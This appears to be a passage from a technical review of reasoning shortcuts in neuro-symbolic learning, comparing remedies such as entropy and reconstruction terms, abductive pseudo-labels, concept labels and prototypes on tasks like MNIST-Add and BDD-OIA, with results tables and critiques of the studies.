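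Wang and colleagues also proposed two remedies, both of which first estimate from the labels alone how common each concept is. In the two-digit task, for example, the share of examples with the label 0 is the square of the share of zeros among the digits. During training, one remedy gives each batch of images provisional concept labels that fit the rule, stay close to the network's own predictions and roughly match the estimated frequencies. The other adjusts the trained network's predictions on test images to match those frequencies.

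With balanced digits, the training remedy raised average accuracy over three runs from 84.2% to 96.1% with three digits per example and from 73.8% to 78.3% with four. With five, accuracy stayed at 59.9%. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 12 points. The gains were steadier on a task with pairs of photographs of animals and vehicles, where the label was the narrowest category that contained both. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 80.2%. An existing remedy for imbalance, designed for examples with one image, lowered accuracy on the same task to 48.7%.

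Adjusting the predictions after training usually helped less. Neither remedy adds missing combinations to the data, so neither can replace one that the rules need to tell two concepts apart.

### Combinations that never occur in training

An extractor can also read every training example correctly and still fail on a new combination. The counting formula includes such cases as shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues point out that guarantees from statistical learning theory, such as sample-size bounds, don't rule them out. They limit the average concept error on data like the training data, so they exclude all shortcuts only if every combination occurs in that data.

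Researchers often hope that explicit rules will help models handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. Marra and colleagues consider this a hypothesis with some encouraging results. In one experiment they cite, a model that learned perception and rules together outperformed purely neural models at generalizing from adding shorter numbers to adding longer ones, and from Tower of Hanoi puzzles with fewer disks to puzzles with more. They call for research on when explicit rules help and how much the benefit depends on the rules remaining valid in the new setting.

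Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, argue that correct concepts are not enough. They used picture puzzles similar to Sudoku and tested three kinds of novelty:

- The clues in the training puzzles came from one set of digits, such as 0 to 4, and the clues in the test puzzles came from the others.
- The training puzzles required only that certain cells differ, and the test puzzles added arithmetic rules.
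- The training puzzles needed only simple strategies, and the test puzzles needed long chains of steps.

The main model extends Logic Tensor Networks. It starts with a probability for each symbol in each cell and revises these step by step to satisfy the rules better. The training loss penalises the model's distance from the solution at every step. The model did well on all three tests without further training. A version that started from symbols instead of images did worse, and so did a baseline described as trained only to recognise symbols.

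The baseline weakens the argument, however. Its training objective compared its final answer with the solved puzzle in a single step, so its failure shows that solving puzzles in one step did not transfer to new ones. It does not show that a model with correct concepts fails. The models also had to learn part of their reasoning, whereas in a predictor with a complete and exact inference layer, correct concepts are enough to give the right label for any combination. Whether the extractor reads the concepts correctly in a new combination depends on how it processes the input. A network that reads each digit separately gives a 7 the same value whatever digit is next to it, but a network that reads both digits at once may not.

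## What does the training objective fail to penalise, and can added terms fix it?

A developer who cannot change the rules or collect new combinations can still change the loss. With label supervision, the loss depends only on the total probability that the extractor gives to the concept vectors that fit the label, not on how it divides that probability among them. Researchers have therefore tried adding terms that depend on this division, most of which need no concept labels.

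### Equal credit for every reading that fits

Leaving aside the green light, suppose a frame labelled "stop" shows a pedestrian and no red light. The extractor gives a probability of 0.5 to "only a red light", 0.2 to "only a pedestrian", 0.1 to "both" and 0.2 to "neither". The first three readings entail "stop", so the label has a probability of 0.8. If the extractor moved 0.1 from "only a pedestrian" to "only a red light", the label's probability would not change, and neither would the loss.

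The derivative of the log-likelihood shows why training doesn't correct this:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x; K)}{\partial p(c \mid x)} = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{(c,y) \models K\}}{p(y \mid x; K)}$$

It is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for each of the three readings that entail "stop", and zero for "neither". Training rewards the correct reading and the two wrong ones equally, and the objective cannot improve further once their probabilities add up to 1.

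The wrong reading can even gain more. If the network computes the probabilities from raw scores with a softmax, the derivative with respect to the score of a compatible vector is

$$p(c \mid x)\left(\frac{1}{p(y \mid x; K)} - 1\right)$$

This is 0.125 for the red light and 0.05 for the pedestrian, so a training step raises the red light's score more, only because the network had already assigned it a higher probability.

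Adding a term *R* with weight λ changes the loss to −log *p*(*y* | *x*; *K*) + λ*R*. The term can reduce the number of shortcuts without penalising the intended concepts only if the intended concepts minimise *R* and at least one shortcut does not.

### When a rule holds because its premise is false

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, describe how this happens with rules of the form "if *P*, then *Q*", which are true whenever *P* is false. In their example, a network learns to classify handwritten digits, but the training images of 6s have no labels. Instead, the network is given a rule that if an image shows a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, the original shows a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as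 a 9, and it then learns nothing about 6s.

This *constraint-satisfaction shortcut* is easier to detect than a reasoning shortcut because the network misclassifies 6s, which an ordinary test on labelled digits would show.

Let *a* be the probability that the rotated image is a 9, and *b* the probability that the original is a 6. In the fuzzy logic that Logic Tensor Networks use, the rule has truth value 1 − *a*(1 − *b*). The gradient that increases *b* is therefore proportional to *a*, and it shrinks as the network lowers *a*. Training on the labelled images also lowers *b*, since none of them has the label 6.

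Li and colleagues rewrite the rule as "not *P*, or *Q*". Each half has a cost, *S*₁ or *S*₂, that is zero when that half holds. The combined cost is

$$S = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 1}\big[\tau S_1 + (1-\tau) S_2\big]$$

The weight τ changes gradually during training, along with the network. The pressure on *Q* is now proportional to 1 − τ, so it doesn't fade just because *P* becomes false. For two statements joined by "and", the method maximises over the weights instead, which concentrates training on the worse violation.

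The method also adjusts how much the rule counts relative to the labels. If μ is the remaining violation, the added loss is roughly

$$\log \delta + \frac{\mu^2}{2\delta^2}$$

where training also updates δ. As violations become smaller, δ decreases, and a violation of a given size costs more. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.8% on the digit task, comparable to training with all the labels.

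However, their loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, and the rule still holds when its premise is false. The shortcut therefore remains an optimal solution, and the weights only make training less likely to end there. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues raised the related objection that the method spreads probability over all concepts that satisfy the rules, including unintended ones.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode the rules as a matrix and compute violations by matrix multiplication. If a combination of *n* statements is forbidden and their truth values are *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the violation is

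$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - (n-1)\Big)$$

The rule about 6s forbids "the rotated image is a 9" together with "the original is not a 6". The violation is therefore max(0, *a* + (1 − *b*) − 1), which simplifies to max(0, *a* − *b*). When *a* is greater than *b*, minimising this pushes *b* up as strongly as it pushes *a* down.

Takemura and Inoue trained each method on 10,000 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. Each example contained a labelled digit, an unlabelled 6 and the same 6 rotated. The table shows some of the results in percent. DeepStochLog is related to DeepProbLog and uses probabilistic grammars.

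| Method | Accuracy, all digits | Rotated 6s not read as 9 | 6s read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without the rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

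The matrix method learned to recognise most 6s, but DeepStochLog did slightly better. On USPS, a collection of digits from postal mail, the matrix method recognised 42.4% of the 6s and DeepStochLog 56.6%. When 9 was the unlabelled digit, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of the 9s in MNIST and 19.4% of those in USPS.

Takemura and Inoue argue that their encoding requires nearly binary truth values, so a network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. But the violation is zero whenever *a* is no greater than *b*, for example when both are 0.05. In the experiment, the premise was still false for 77.7% of the rotated 6s. They also don't explain why the method of Li and colleagues, which did well in its original study, recognised no 6s here.

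The next test for reasoning shortcuts used MNIST-Half, which has two. A model that learns either one reads 0 and 1 correctly but misreads the other three digits, which gives a digit accuracy of about 41% on the MNIST test images. The matrix method and NeurASP, which uses an answer set solver, both scored 41.1%. Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss scored 19.1%, which is the share of zeros among those images, and DeepProbLog scored 0.2%. The last three methods scored too low to have learned either shortcut, so their models probably failed to learn the sums at all.

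Adding the example 0 + 2 = 2 removes both shortcuts. The matrix method's accuracy then rose to 68.3%, and adding two more sums raised it to 99.5%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. The added examples, not the matrix method, removed the shortcuts, although the method made better use of the examples than most of its rivals.

### Keeping different inputs apart

One way to penalise an extractor that gives different digits the same name is to make it preserve enough information to redraw the image. A second network, the *decoder*, tries to reconstruct the input *x* from the concepts *c* and some extra variables *z*, which represent style, such as the slant of the handwriting. The *reconstruction penalty* is

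$$R(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,z) \sim p(c,z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid c, z)\big]$$

The reconstruction loss is high when the decoder gives the original image a low probability. If the extractor maps both a 2 and a 5 to the concept 4, the concept does not determine which digit the decoder should draw. This argument assumes that the decoder's other input, *z*, contains only style. If *z* also encodes the digit's identity, the decoder can redraw the image perfectly even when the concept is wrong.

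As in the XOR example, a deterministic remapping that minimises the reconstruction penalty keeps distinct concept vectors distinct. The penalty therefore rules out merging concepts but not permuting them. In the toy version of MNIST-Add with two training examples, it excludes the 24 of 59 shortcuts that give two digits the same name. The other 35 remain, including the one that reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 1 and 4. For an unrestricted extractor on the full MNIST-Add task, a perfect reconstruction penalty reduces the number of solutions from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to 10⁴⁹.

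In the driving task without the green light, the penalty rules out the car that reports every pedestrian as a red light, because that car gives frames with different contents the same description. It doesn't rule out a car that swaps the two names, which stops correctly and whose decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the extractor reports a red light. An ambulance with the same extractor would still drive towards pedestrians in an emergency.

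In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained a network and a decoder on the XOR of three bits. The network predicted the labels and the decoder recovered the bits, but the learned concepts were still wrong.

Reconstruction is also difficult for real photographs, because a decoder needs far more than a list of traffic lights and pedestrians to redraw a street scene. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues note that the decoder may need object outlines or bounding boxes, and they consider reconstruction impractical for complex scenes.

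*Contrastive learning* has a similar effect without a decoder. The developer makes a slightly altered copy *x*⁺ of each image, for example by shifting it a few pixels, and trains the network to give both versions the same concepts and other images different ones. A common loss is InfoNCE:

$$L(x) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(x, x^+)/T\big)}{\sum_{x'} \exp\big(s(x, x')/T\big)}$$

Here *s* measures how similar the predicted concepts are, *T* controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between degrees of similarity, and the sum covers the altered copy and the other images in the batch. The loss is high for an extractor that reads both 3s and 5s as 4, because it predicts the same concept for different images, but not for one that consistently swaps 3 and 5.

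A contrastive loss is easier to train with than a decoder, but it has no proven effect on the number of shortcuts. A batch usually contains several images of the same digit, and unless the developer knows which these are, the loss pushes two 3s apart as if they were different digits. The alterations made to each image must also preserve the concept, which rules out rotating a 6 by 180 degrees because it would then look like a 9. The overview lists no tests of contrastive learning as a remedy for shortcuts on the benchmarks it covers.

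### Spreading the predictions

*Entropy maximisation* discourages a network from using only a few concept values. The version that Marconato and colleagues tested in 2023 averages the predictions for each concept over many inputs and adds the penalty

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H\big[p(C_i)\big]$$

where *k* is the number of concepts and *H* is the entropy, scaled so that a uniform distribution has the value 1. A network that reads every image as 0 has the maximum penalty. The penalty is zero when every value of each concept is equally common.

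The penalty is meant to prevent merged concepts, but because real concepts are seldom equally common, it can be lower for an extractor that merges them than for the correct one. Suppose that among 1,000 frames, 500 show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 450 show only a red light and 50 show only a pedestrian. The correct extractor predicts pedestrians in 5% of frames, and its penalty is about 0.36. An extractor that predicts both a red light and a pedestrian in every frame labelled "stop" also gets every label right, but its penalty is zero because it predicts each concept in exactly half the frames.

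Permuting the names of the values doesn't change the entropy penalty, even when all values are equally common. If half the bits in the XOR task are 1s, half are still 1s after every bit is flipped. According to the overview, there is no known proof that entropy maximisation reduces the number of shortcuts, though it takes little compute and discourages constant predictions.

*Smoothing* limits how confident the extractor can be about any single input. A developer can do this by scaling down the network's raw scores or penalising high ones. Yang and colleagues assume such a limit in their bound with the factor η:

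$$\frac{\max_c\, p(c \mid x)}{\min_c\, p(c \mid x)} \le \eta$$

This excludes every deterministic shortcut, but it also excludes the intended solution, which gives the correct vector a probability of 1.

If η is 9 and the extractor can give each concept vector for the earlier "stop" frame any probability within this limit, the label is most likely when the three readings that entail "stop" each have a probability of 9/28 and "neither" has 1/28. The label then has a probability of about 0.96. The extractor is no longer confident in a wrong reading, but it still doesn't identify the pedestrian, because it gives the correct reading the same probability as each of the two wrong ones.

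A looser form of smoothing might only cap the highest probability, for example at 0.5. An even mixture of "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian" stays within this cap and gives "stop" a probability of 1, so it is a mixed shortcut for a probabilistic inference layer. This uncertainty can still be useful as a warning, and some researchers train ensembles to express it.

The reconstruction, contrastive, entropy-maximisation and smoothing terms do not depend on what the concept values are called. If a permutation of the names leaves every training label unchanged, applying it to the intended extractor also leaves these four terms unchanged. The decoder can learn to reverse the permutation, altered copies of an image still get matching concepts, and the probabilities are the same numbers under different names. So no weighting of these terms can distinguish the intended names from the permuted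 ones. Distinguishing them requires information that links a name to what the input shows, such as a concept label, a labelled example image or a further rule.

### Pseudo-labels and the distance that selects them

In abductive learning, the distance function determines which of the compatible concept vectors becomes the training target, or *pseudo-label*. Yang and colleagues compare four choices:

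- With a distance that is always zero, all compatible vectors tie, and the method picks one at random.
- The Hamming distance counts how many concepts differ from the network's prediction, so the method changes as few of them as possible.
- A distance based on the network's own confidence selects the compatible vector that the network considers most likely.
- A distance based on a second, pre-trained network selects the vector that this network considers most likely.

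Random selection works better than it might seem if one network reads every digit separately. Suppose the network sees images of a 0, each paired with a random second digit. The label 0 allows only one value for the first digit, the label 1 allows two, and so on up to the label 9, which allows ten. The pseudo-label for the image is therefore 0 in this fraction of cases:

$$\frac{1}{10}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\Big) \approx 29\%$$

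It is 1 in about 19% of cases, and larger digits are even rarer. The correct value is the most common one because it fits every label, so the network can learn it even when most pseudo-labels are wrong.

By contrast, a confidence-based distance can reinforce mistakes. If the network assigns 3 and 6 a slightly higher probability than 4 and 5 for the label 9, it trains on 3 and 6, which raises their probability further.

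Yang and colleagues proved two results about the *shortcut risk*, which they define as the concept loss minus the training loss. For random selection,

$$R^{\mathrm{ABL}} \le R - \frac{\ln|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\big(|\mathcal{C}| - \widehat{\mathrm{KC}} - 1\big)$$

Here *R* is the shortcut risk of a probabilistic predictor, |𝒞| is the number of concept vectors and K̂C is the knowledge complexity measured on the training data. In the driving task with eight concept vectors and a knowledge complexity of 4, the risk for abductive learning is lower by at least 0.89.

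They conclude from this that abductive learning is less prone to shortcuts. But the risk is defined as the concept loss minus the training loss, and for any given extractor the concept loss is the same under both methods. The risk is lower for abductive learning only because its training loss is higher. If *n* vectors fit a label, the average of their individual losses is at least ln *n* higher than the loss on their total probability. The theorem therefore shows that the training loss of abductive learning understates the concept loss by less, not that the learned concepts are better.

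The other result covers distance functions that rarely select a wrong vector. If each wrong vector has a probability of at most κ of becoming the pseudo-label, and the extractor satisfies the smoothing condition above, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^{\mathrm{ABL}}\big] \le \eta^2\,\big(|\mathcal{C}| - \mathrm{KC} - 1\big)\,\kappa$$

The risk approaches zero as κ does. In the driving task, the bound is 3η²κ. But κ is small only when the pseudo-labels are almost always correct, so the main difficulty is finding a distance function that makes them correct.

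The experiments illustrate this. Yang and colleagues made six versions of MNIST-Add with 30,000 training examples each, and the rules left more ambiguity at each level. The digit accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Level I | Level VI | Average of six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 22.9 | 2.8 | 31.7 |
| Abductive, random | 82.2 | 31.6 | 54.0 |
| Abductive, Hamming | 80.6 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
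| Abductive, own confidence | 89.6 | 4.0 | 58.0 |
| Abductive, pre-trained network | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

Among the abductive methods without pre-training, the network's confidence was the best guide at level I but the worst at level VI. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points for random selection at level I. Only the pre-trained network was reliable throughout, and it used knowledge of the digits from outside the task.

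On BDD-OIA, concept accuracy was 57.7% for DeepProbLog, 77.0% for random selection and 85.1% with a pre-trained network. Accuracy on the driving actions was 69.0%, 75.2% and 74.0%, respectively, so using a pre-trained network gave the most accurate concepts but slightly less accurate actions than random selection.

Training on simple examples before complex ones may also help. *Curriculum Abductive Learning for Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2025) reports that this order produces better concepts, especially on difficult tasks. This is plausible because an example with few compatible vectors is more likely to give a correct pseudo-label. A sum of 0, for instance, always gives the correct one because every digit must be 0.

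### Combining terms on MNIST-EvenOdd

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction and entropy, separately and together, on MNIST-EvenOdd. The training data contains only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right, for example by reading 0 and 6 as 5 and 1.

Takemura and colleagues' verifier found 35 shortcuts on the rsbench version. Perfect reconstruction should exclude all but one of them, because only that one gives every digit a different name. A model with that shortcut misreads every digit.

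The table gives F1 scores for labels and concepts, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs. Every model processed each digit separately. "Concept labels" means that some training digits had labels, but not enough to determine the concepts by themselves.

| Added to the label loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
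| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction, entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction, concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy, concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

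Without extra terms, all three models misread almost every digit, and adding a reconstruction term alone didn't help any of them. These results contradict the 2026 overview, which marks reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on tasks derived from MNIST-Add.

Adding only an entropy term raised the concept score for Logic Tensor Networks to 53.9, but the label score fell to 81.9, so these models no longer fitted the training task well. Adding a reconstruction term as well restored the label score to 97.9 but lowered the concept score to 38.1, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points across runs.

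Combining the entropy term with concept labels worked well for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, although neither was enough alone. This is probably because a few concept labels tie some digits to their correct values, while the entropy term discourages the network from assigning those values to other digits as well. Adding reconstruction made a further difference only for DeepProbLog, where it raised the concept score from 88.0 to 96.2 and made the runs more consistent.

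Of the three models, the semantic loss did worst with all three additions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that it has more freedom because a separate neural layer predicts its labels. It can keep its label score above 99 however badly it predicts the concepts, whereas the other two models derive their answers from the concepts. Its best average, 61.5, came from combining reconstruction with concept labels, and adding entropy to that pair lowered the average to 47.2.

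The entropy term helped modestly on real driving scenes. On BDD-OIA, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 and its label score from 71.4 to 72.1, but the model still gave many different scenes the same concept vector for some driving actions.

Some terms also work against each other. According to the overview, strong smoothing conflicts with both concept labels and reconstruction. Smoothing keeps the extractor uncertain, but the extractor must be confident to match a concept label, and the decoder needs concepts that carry as much information as possible to reconstruct the input.

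Each added term also needs a weight, and developers without concept labels cannot directly tell which weight gives the best concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues chose such settings by label performance on a validation set, as is common in the field. A developer who chose between the rows of the table in the same way would train DeepProbLog with entropy alone, which has the highest label score, 98.1, but a concept score of 0.1.

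## How far do concept labels help, and how few are enough?

A concept label records what an image shows, for example that a frame contains a pedestrian. It can therefore rule out a swap of names, which the unsupervised terms cannot do. Training on such labels, known as *concept supervision*, adds the concept errors to the usual loss:

$$-\log p(y \mid x; K) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in I} \log p(C_i = g_i \mid x)$$

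Here *I* is the set of labelled concepts, *g*ᵢ is the annotated value and λ is a weight. Concept supervision changes both the data and the objective, because the images need annotations and the loss has to use them. Marconato and colleagues classed it as a change to the data in 2023 and as a change to the objective in their 2026 overview.

### What partial labels leave open

Let *S* be the set of true concept vectors for which the training data has concept labels. If the annotations are correct, an optimal deterministic remapping must give the right task labels and also satisfy

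$$\bigwedge_{g \in S}\;\bigwedge_{i \in I} \alpha_i(g) = g_i$$

If *S* contains every possible vector and *I* every concept, only the identity is left. Partial labels leave more freedom. For the driving rule without the green light, with all four combinations in the training data, an unrestricted extractor has the following numbers of shortcuts:

| Frames with concept labels | Labelled concepts | Shortcuts left |
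|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26 |
| Only a pedestrian | Both | 8 |
| Only a pedestrian, or only a red light | Both | 2 |
| All | Pedestrian | 3 |
| All | Both | 0 |

Labelling the pedestrian in every frame leaves the same three shortcuts as training on the ambulance's task. The ambulance's label in an emergency depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, so it gives the same information as a pedestrian label.

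A sufficiently flexible extractor can fit every annotation and still get unlabeled combinations of concepts wrong. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a developer would have to annotate all possible combinations. The full BDD-OIA task has 21 yes-or-no concepts and therefore about 2.1 million combinations, although its rules exclude some of them. The data set has about 22,500 frames, so annotating every frame would cover at most about 1% of the combinations.

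Each label rules out many more shortcuts if the architecture applies it across different combinations of concepts. In the toy version of MNIST-Add with the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network that reads each digit separately has 59 shortcuts. Labelling the 4 also fixes the 5, because the two must add up to 9. This leaves five shortcuts, which labelling the 3 removes. By contrast, an extractor that reads both images at once could have labels for 99 of the 100 digit pairs and still read the unlabelled pair, a 4 and a 5, as any two digits that add up to 9.

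### Full annotation on real driving scenes

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested concept supervision on BDD-OIA. The model had to predict which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. They used DeepProbLog because it was the only one of their three models guaranteed to comply with the rules. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs.

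| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra unlabelled concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21.1 points and lowered its action score by 3.2. Without these labels, the extractor can output any concept vector that gives the right actions. Adding them means it must also match the annotations, and no extractor can fit both if the annotated concepts imply different actions from the recorded ones. An extractor trained only on concept labels predicted concepts about as accurately as DeepProbLog did with labels, but applying the rules to its concepts gave the worst action score in the table.

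The clearest failure was on left turns. In many frames where a left turn was possible, the concepts that would justify it were annotated as absent. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict that these concepts were absent, and concept labels didn't prevent the model from giving different scenes the same concept vector.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe other problems with the annotations. Some frames have both "move forward" and "stop" as labels, which the rules forbid. One frame has the label "rider" although the rider has already moved away. Another has no label for the pedestrians crossing at a red light, because the light was the reason for stopping.

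That last error matters more than ordinary noise because, if annotators made it consistently, an extractor would learn to report only a red light whenever a frame showed both. The car would still stop, so the label loss would not correct the mistake, and training on the concept labels would reinforce it. This remapping is one of the 26 shortcuts in the simplified task.

### One labelled image per concept value

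Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried to make do with very few labels by using *prototypes*. A network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and the prototype μ of a concept value is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The model classifies a new image with embedding *z* by its distance to each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

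Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and is far from all the other prototypes. The model then gives 4 a probability of about 0.88 and 9 a probability of about 0.12.

Training minimises the usual neuro-symbolic loss *L* on the images without concept labels. If a concept value has several labelled examples, the model also learns to classify some of them by their distance to the average of the others. Andolfi and Giunchiglia derive how *L* moves an embedding:

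$$\nabla_z L = 2\sum_{c} \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_c}\, p_c \Big(\mu_c - \sum_{c'} p_{c'}\,\mu_{c'}\Big)$$

Because of the factor *p*_c, a distant prototype has almost no influence, so the rules mostly decide between values whose prototypes the image already resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia present this as an advantage over standard networks, but a standard softmax layer has the same formula, with weight vectors in place of prototypes and without the factor 2. Training can move those weight vectors freely, however, so the vector named "4" can come to represent any digit, whereas the prototype for 4 is always the average of images that someone has labelled as 4.

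The method's guarantee assumes that all images with the same concept value are closest to the same prototype, and that different values have different prototypes. Under these assumptions, every optimal deterministic solution correctly names each value that has at least one labelled example. One label per value therefore removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the network has already sorted the images into the right groups, so that each label only has to name a group. He and Li's analysis started from a similar assumption. The assumption is plausible for handwritten digits, but the overview warns that good prototypes may be hard to find when concepts are entangled or have no clear visual form.

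Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the method on three tasks over ten runs. For MNIST-EvenOdd they labelled ten images, one per digit. For Kand-Logic, in which the model compares patterns of coloured shapes across three pictures, they labelled nine shapes. For BDD-OIA they annotated all 21 concepts in 126 frames, for a total of 2,646 annotations. They also pre-trained ordinary extractors on the labelled examples, adding over 150 altered copies on the first two tasks. The table shows concept F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

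| Task | Model | No concept labels | Pre-trained on labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

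Prototypes made a large difference on MNIST-EvenOdd. On Kand-Logic, pre-training on the same labels did almost as well, so most of the gain came from the labels. The result on BDD-OIA is weak because the score rose only from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of 15 points. However, *concept collapse*, which measures how many of the possible concept values or combinations the model never predicts, fell from 82% to 35%. The score of 8 without labels is far below the 39.4 from 2023, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

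Spreading the labels over all the values mattered more than having many labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also labelled every 4 and every 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd without prototypes, and the concept scores were only 1 for DeepProbLog, 12 for Logic Tensor Networks and 22 for the semantic loss. In theory, labelling the 4s should have been enough for all five even digits, because the training sums connect them. The count of shortcuts assumes that training reaches the optimum of the combined loss, and the remaining errors therefore show that it did not.

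Adding images without concept labels can make the learned concepts worse. On BDD-OIA, a standard DeepProbLog model trained on the same annotated frames lost concept accuracy as Andolfi and Giunchiglia added frames with only action labels. Training on the added frames rewards every concept vector that fits the action, and this can outweigh a few annotations. The added frames affected the prototype model much less.

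Prototypes still need an example of nearly every value. If a value has none, the method places its prototype at random near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 94 to 65 when one value had no example and to 42 when two had none.

### Prototypes without a task-specific loss

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combined prototypes with a search through the concept vectors that fit each label. Their method, Soft-PNet, appeared in September 2026. It replaces the differentiable version of the rules, which developers otherwise have to write for each task, with a stored list of valid solutions. For each training example, it works as follows:

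1. It selects several concept vectors from the list that fit the label.
2. It regularly proposes replacements for them and tends to accept those that the prototypes make more probable.
3. It gives each selected vector *c* a weight proportional to *p*(*c* | *x*)^(1/γ), where *p* comes from the prototypes and γ controls how strongly the best vector dominates.
4. It adds up the weights for each concept value and trains the network towards the resulting probabilities.

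Suppose two digits have the label 10, and the prototypes give the pair (4, 6) a probability of 0.3 and the pair (2, 8) a probability of 0.1. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the target for the first image is a 4 with probability 0.75 and a 2 with probability 0.25. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The method resembles abductive learning, but trains on a weighted mixture of candidates instead of a single one.

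Galván-López and colleagues used one labelled image per concept value, plus altered copies of it, and averaged their results over ten runs. They compared their method against an earlier search method that relies on the network's own predictions and against the semantic loss with prototypes. The figures are percentages, with concept accuracy first and label accuracy second.

| Task | Search without prototypes | Semantic loss with prototypes | Soft-PNet |
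|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3 / 5.1 | 85.4 / 73.8 | 96.4 / 93.0 |
| Visual Sudoku (4 × 4) | 31.8 / 75.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 89.8 |
| Kand-Logic | not applicable | 91.5 / 83.8 | 90.3 / 81.6 |

Soft-PNet's lead on MNIST-EvenOdd is uncertain because it depends on which result is used for the semantic loss with prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98% concept accuracy for that method, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but it reached only 85.4% in the rerun, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Soft-PNet's accuracy is no higher than the original figure. Soft-PNet does train faster, taking about half as long per pass through the Sudoku data and about 15% less time on the other two tasks.

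Galván-López and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the Sudoku task. Digit accuracy fell to 90.0% without prototypes in the search, but to 73.0% with only one candidate per example, and with one candidate the model classified boards as valid or invalid no better than chance. These results don't support their conclusion that the prototypes matter most. The version without prototypes in the search also can't have reached 90.0% from the rules alone, because the rules of Sudoku don't distinguish one digit from another, so the labelled images must still have influenced it in some other way. They leave BDD-OIA, where prototypes had helped least, for future work.

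### How many labels are enough?

Takemura and colleagues give bounds for a learner that knows every mapping the rules allow and can ask for the true name of one group of images at a time. They assume that no two groups share a name. With *k* shortcuts and *r* possible names, the learner needs at least

$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$$

questions, because each answer has at most *r* possible values and *q* answers can therefore distinguish at most *r*^*q* mappings. It never needs more than one question for each group on which the valid mappings disagree.

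In the example with four digits and eight valid mappings, the bounds are two and four questions. Two are enough, just as two added constraints were enough to repair the rules.

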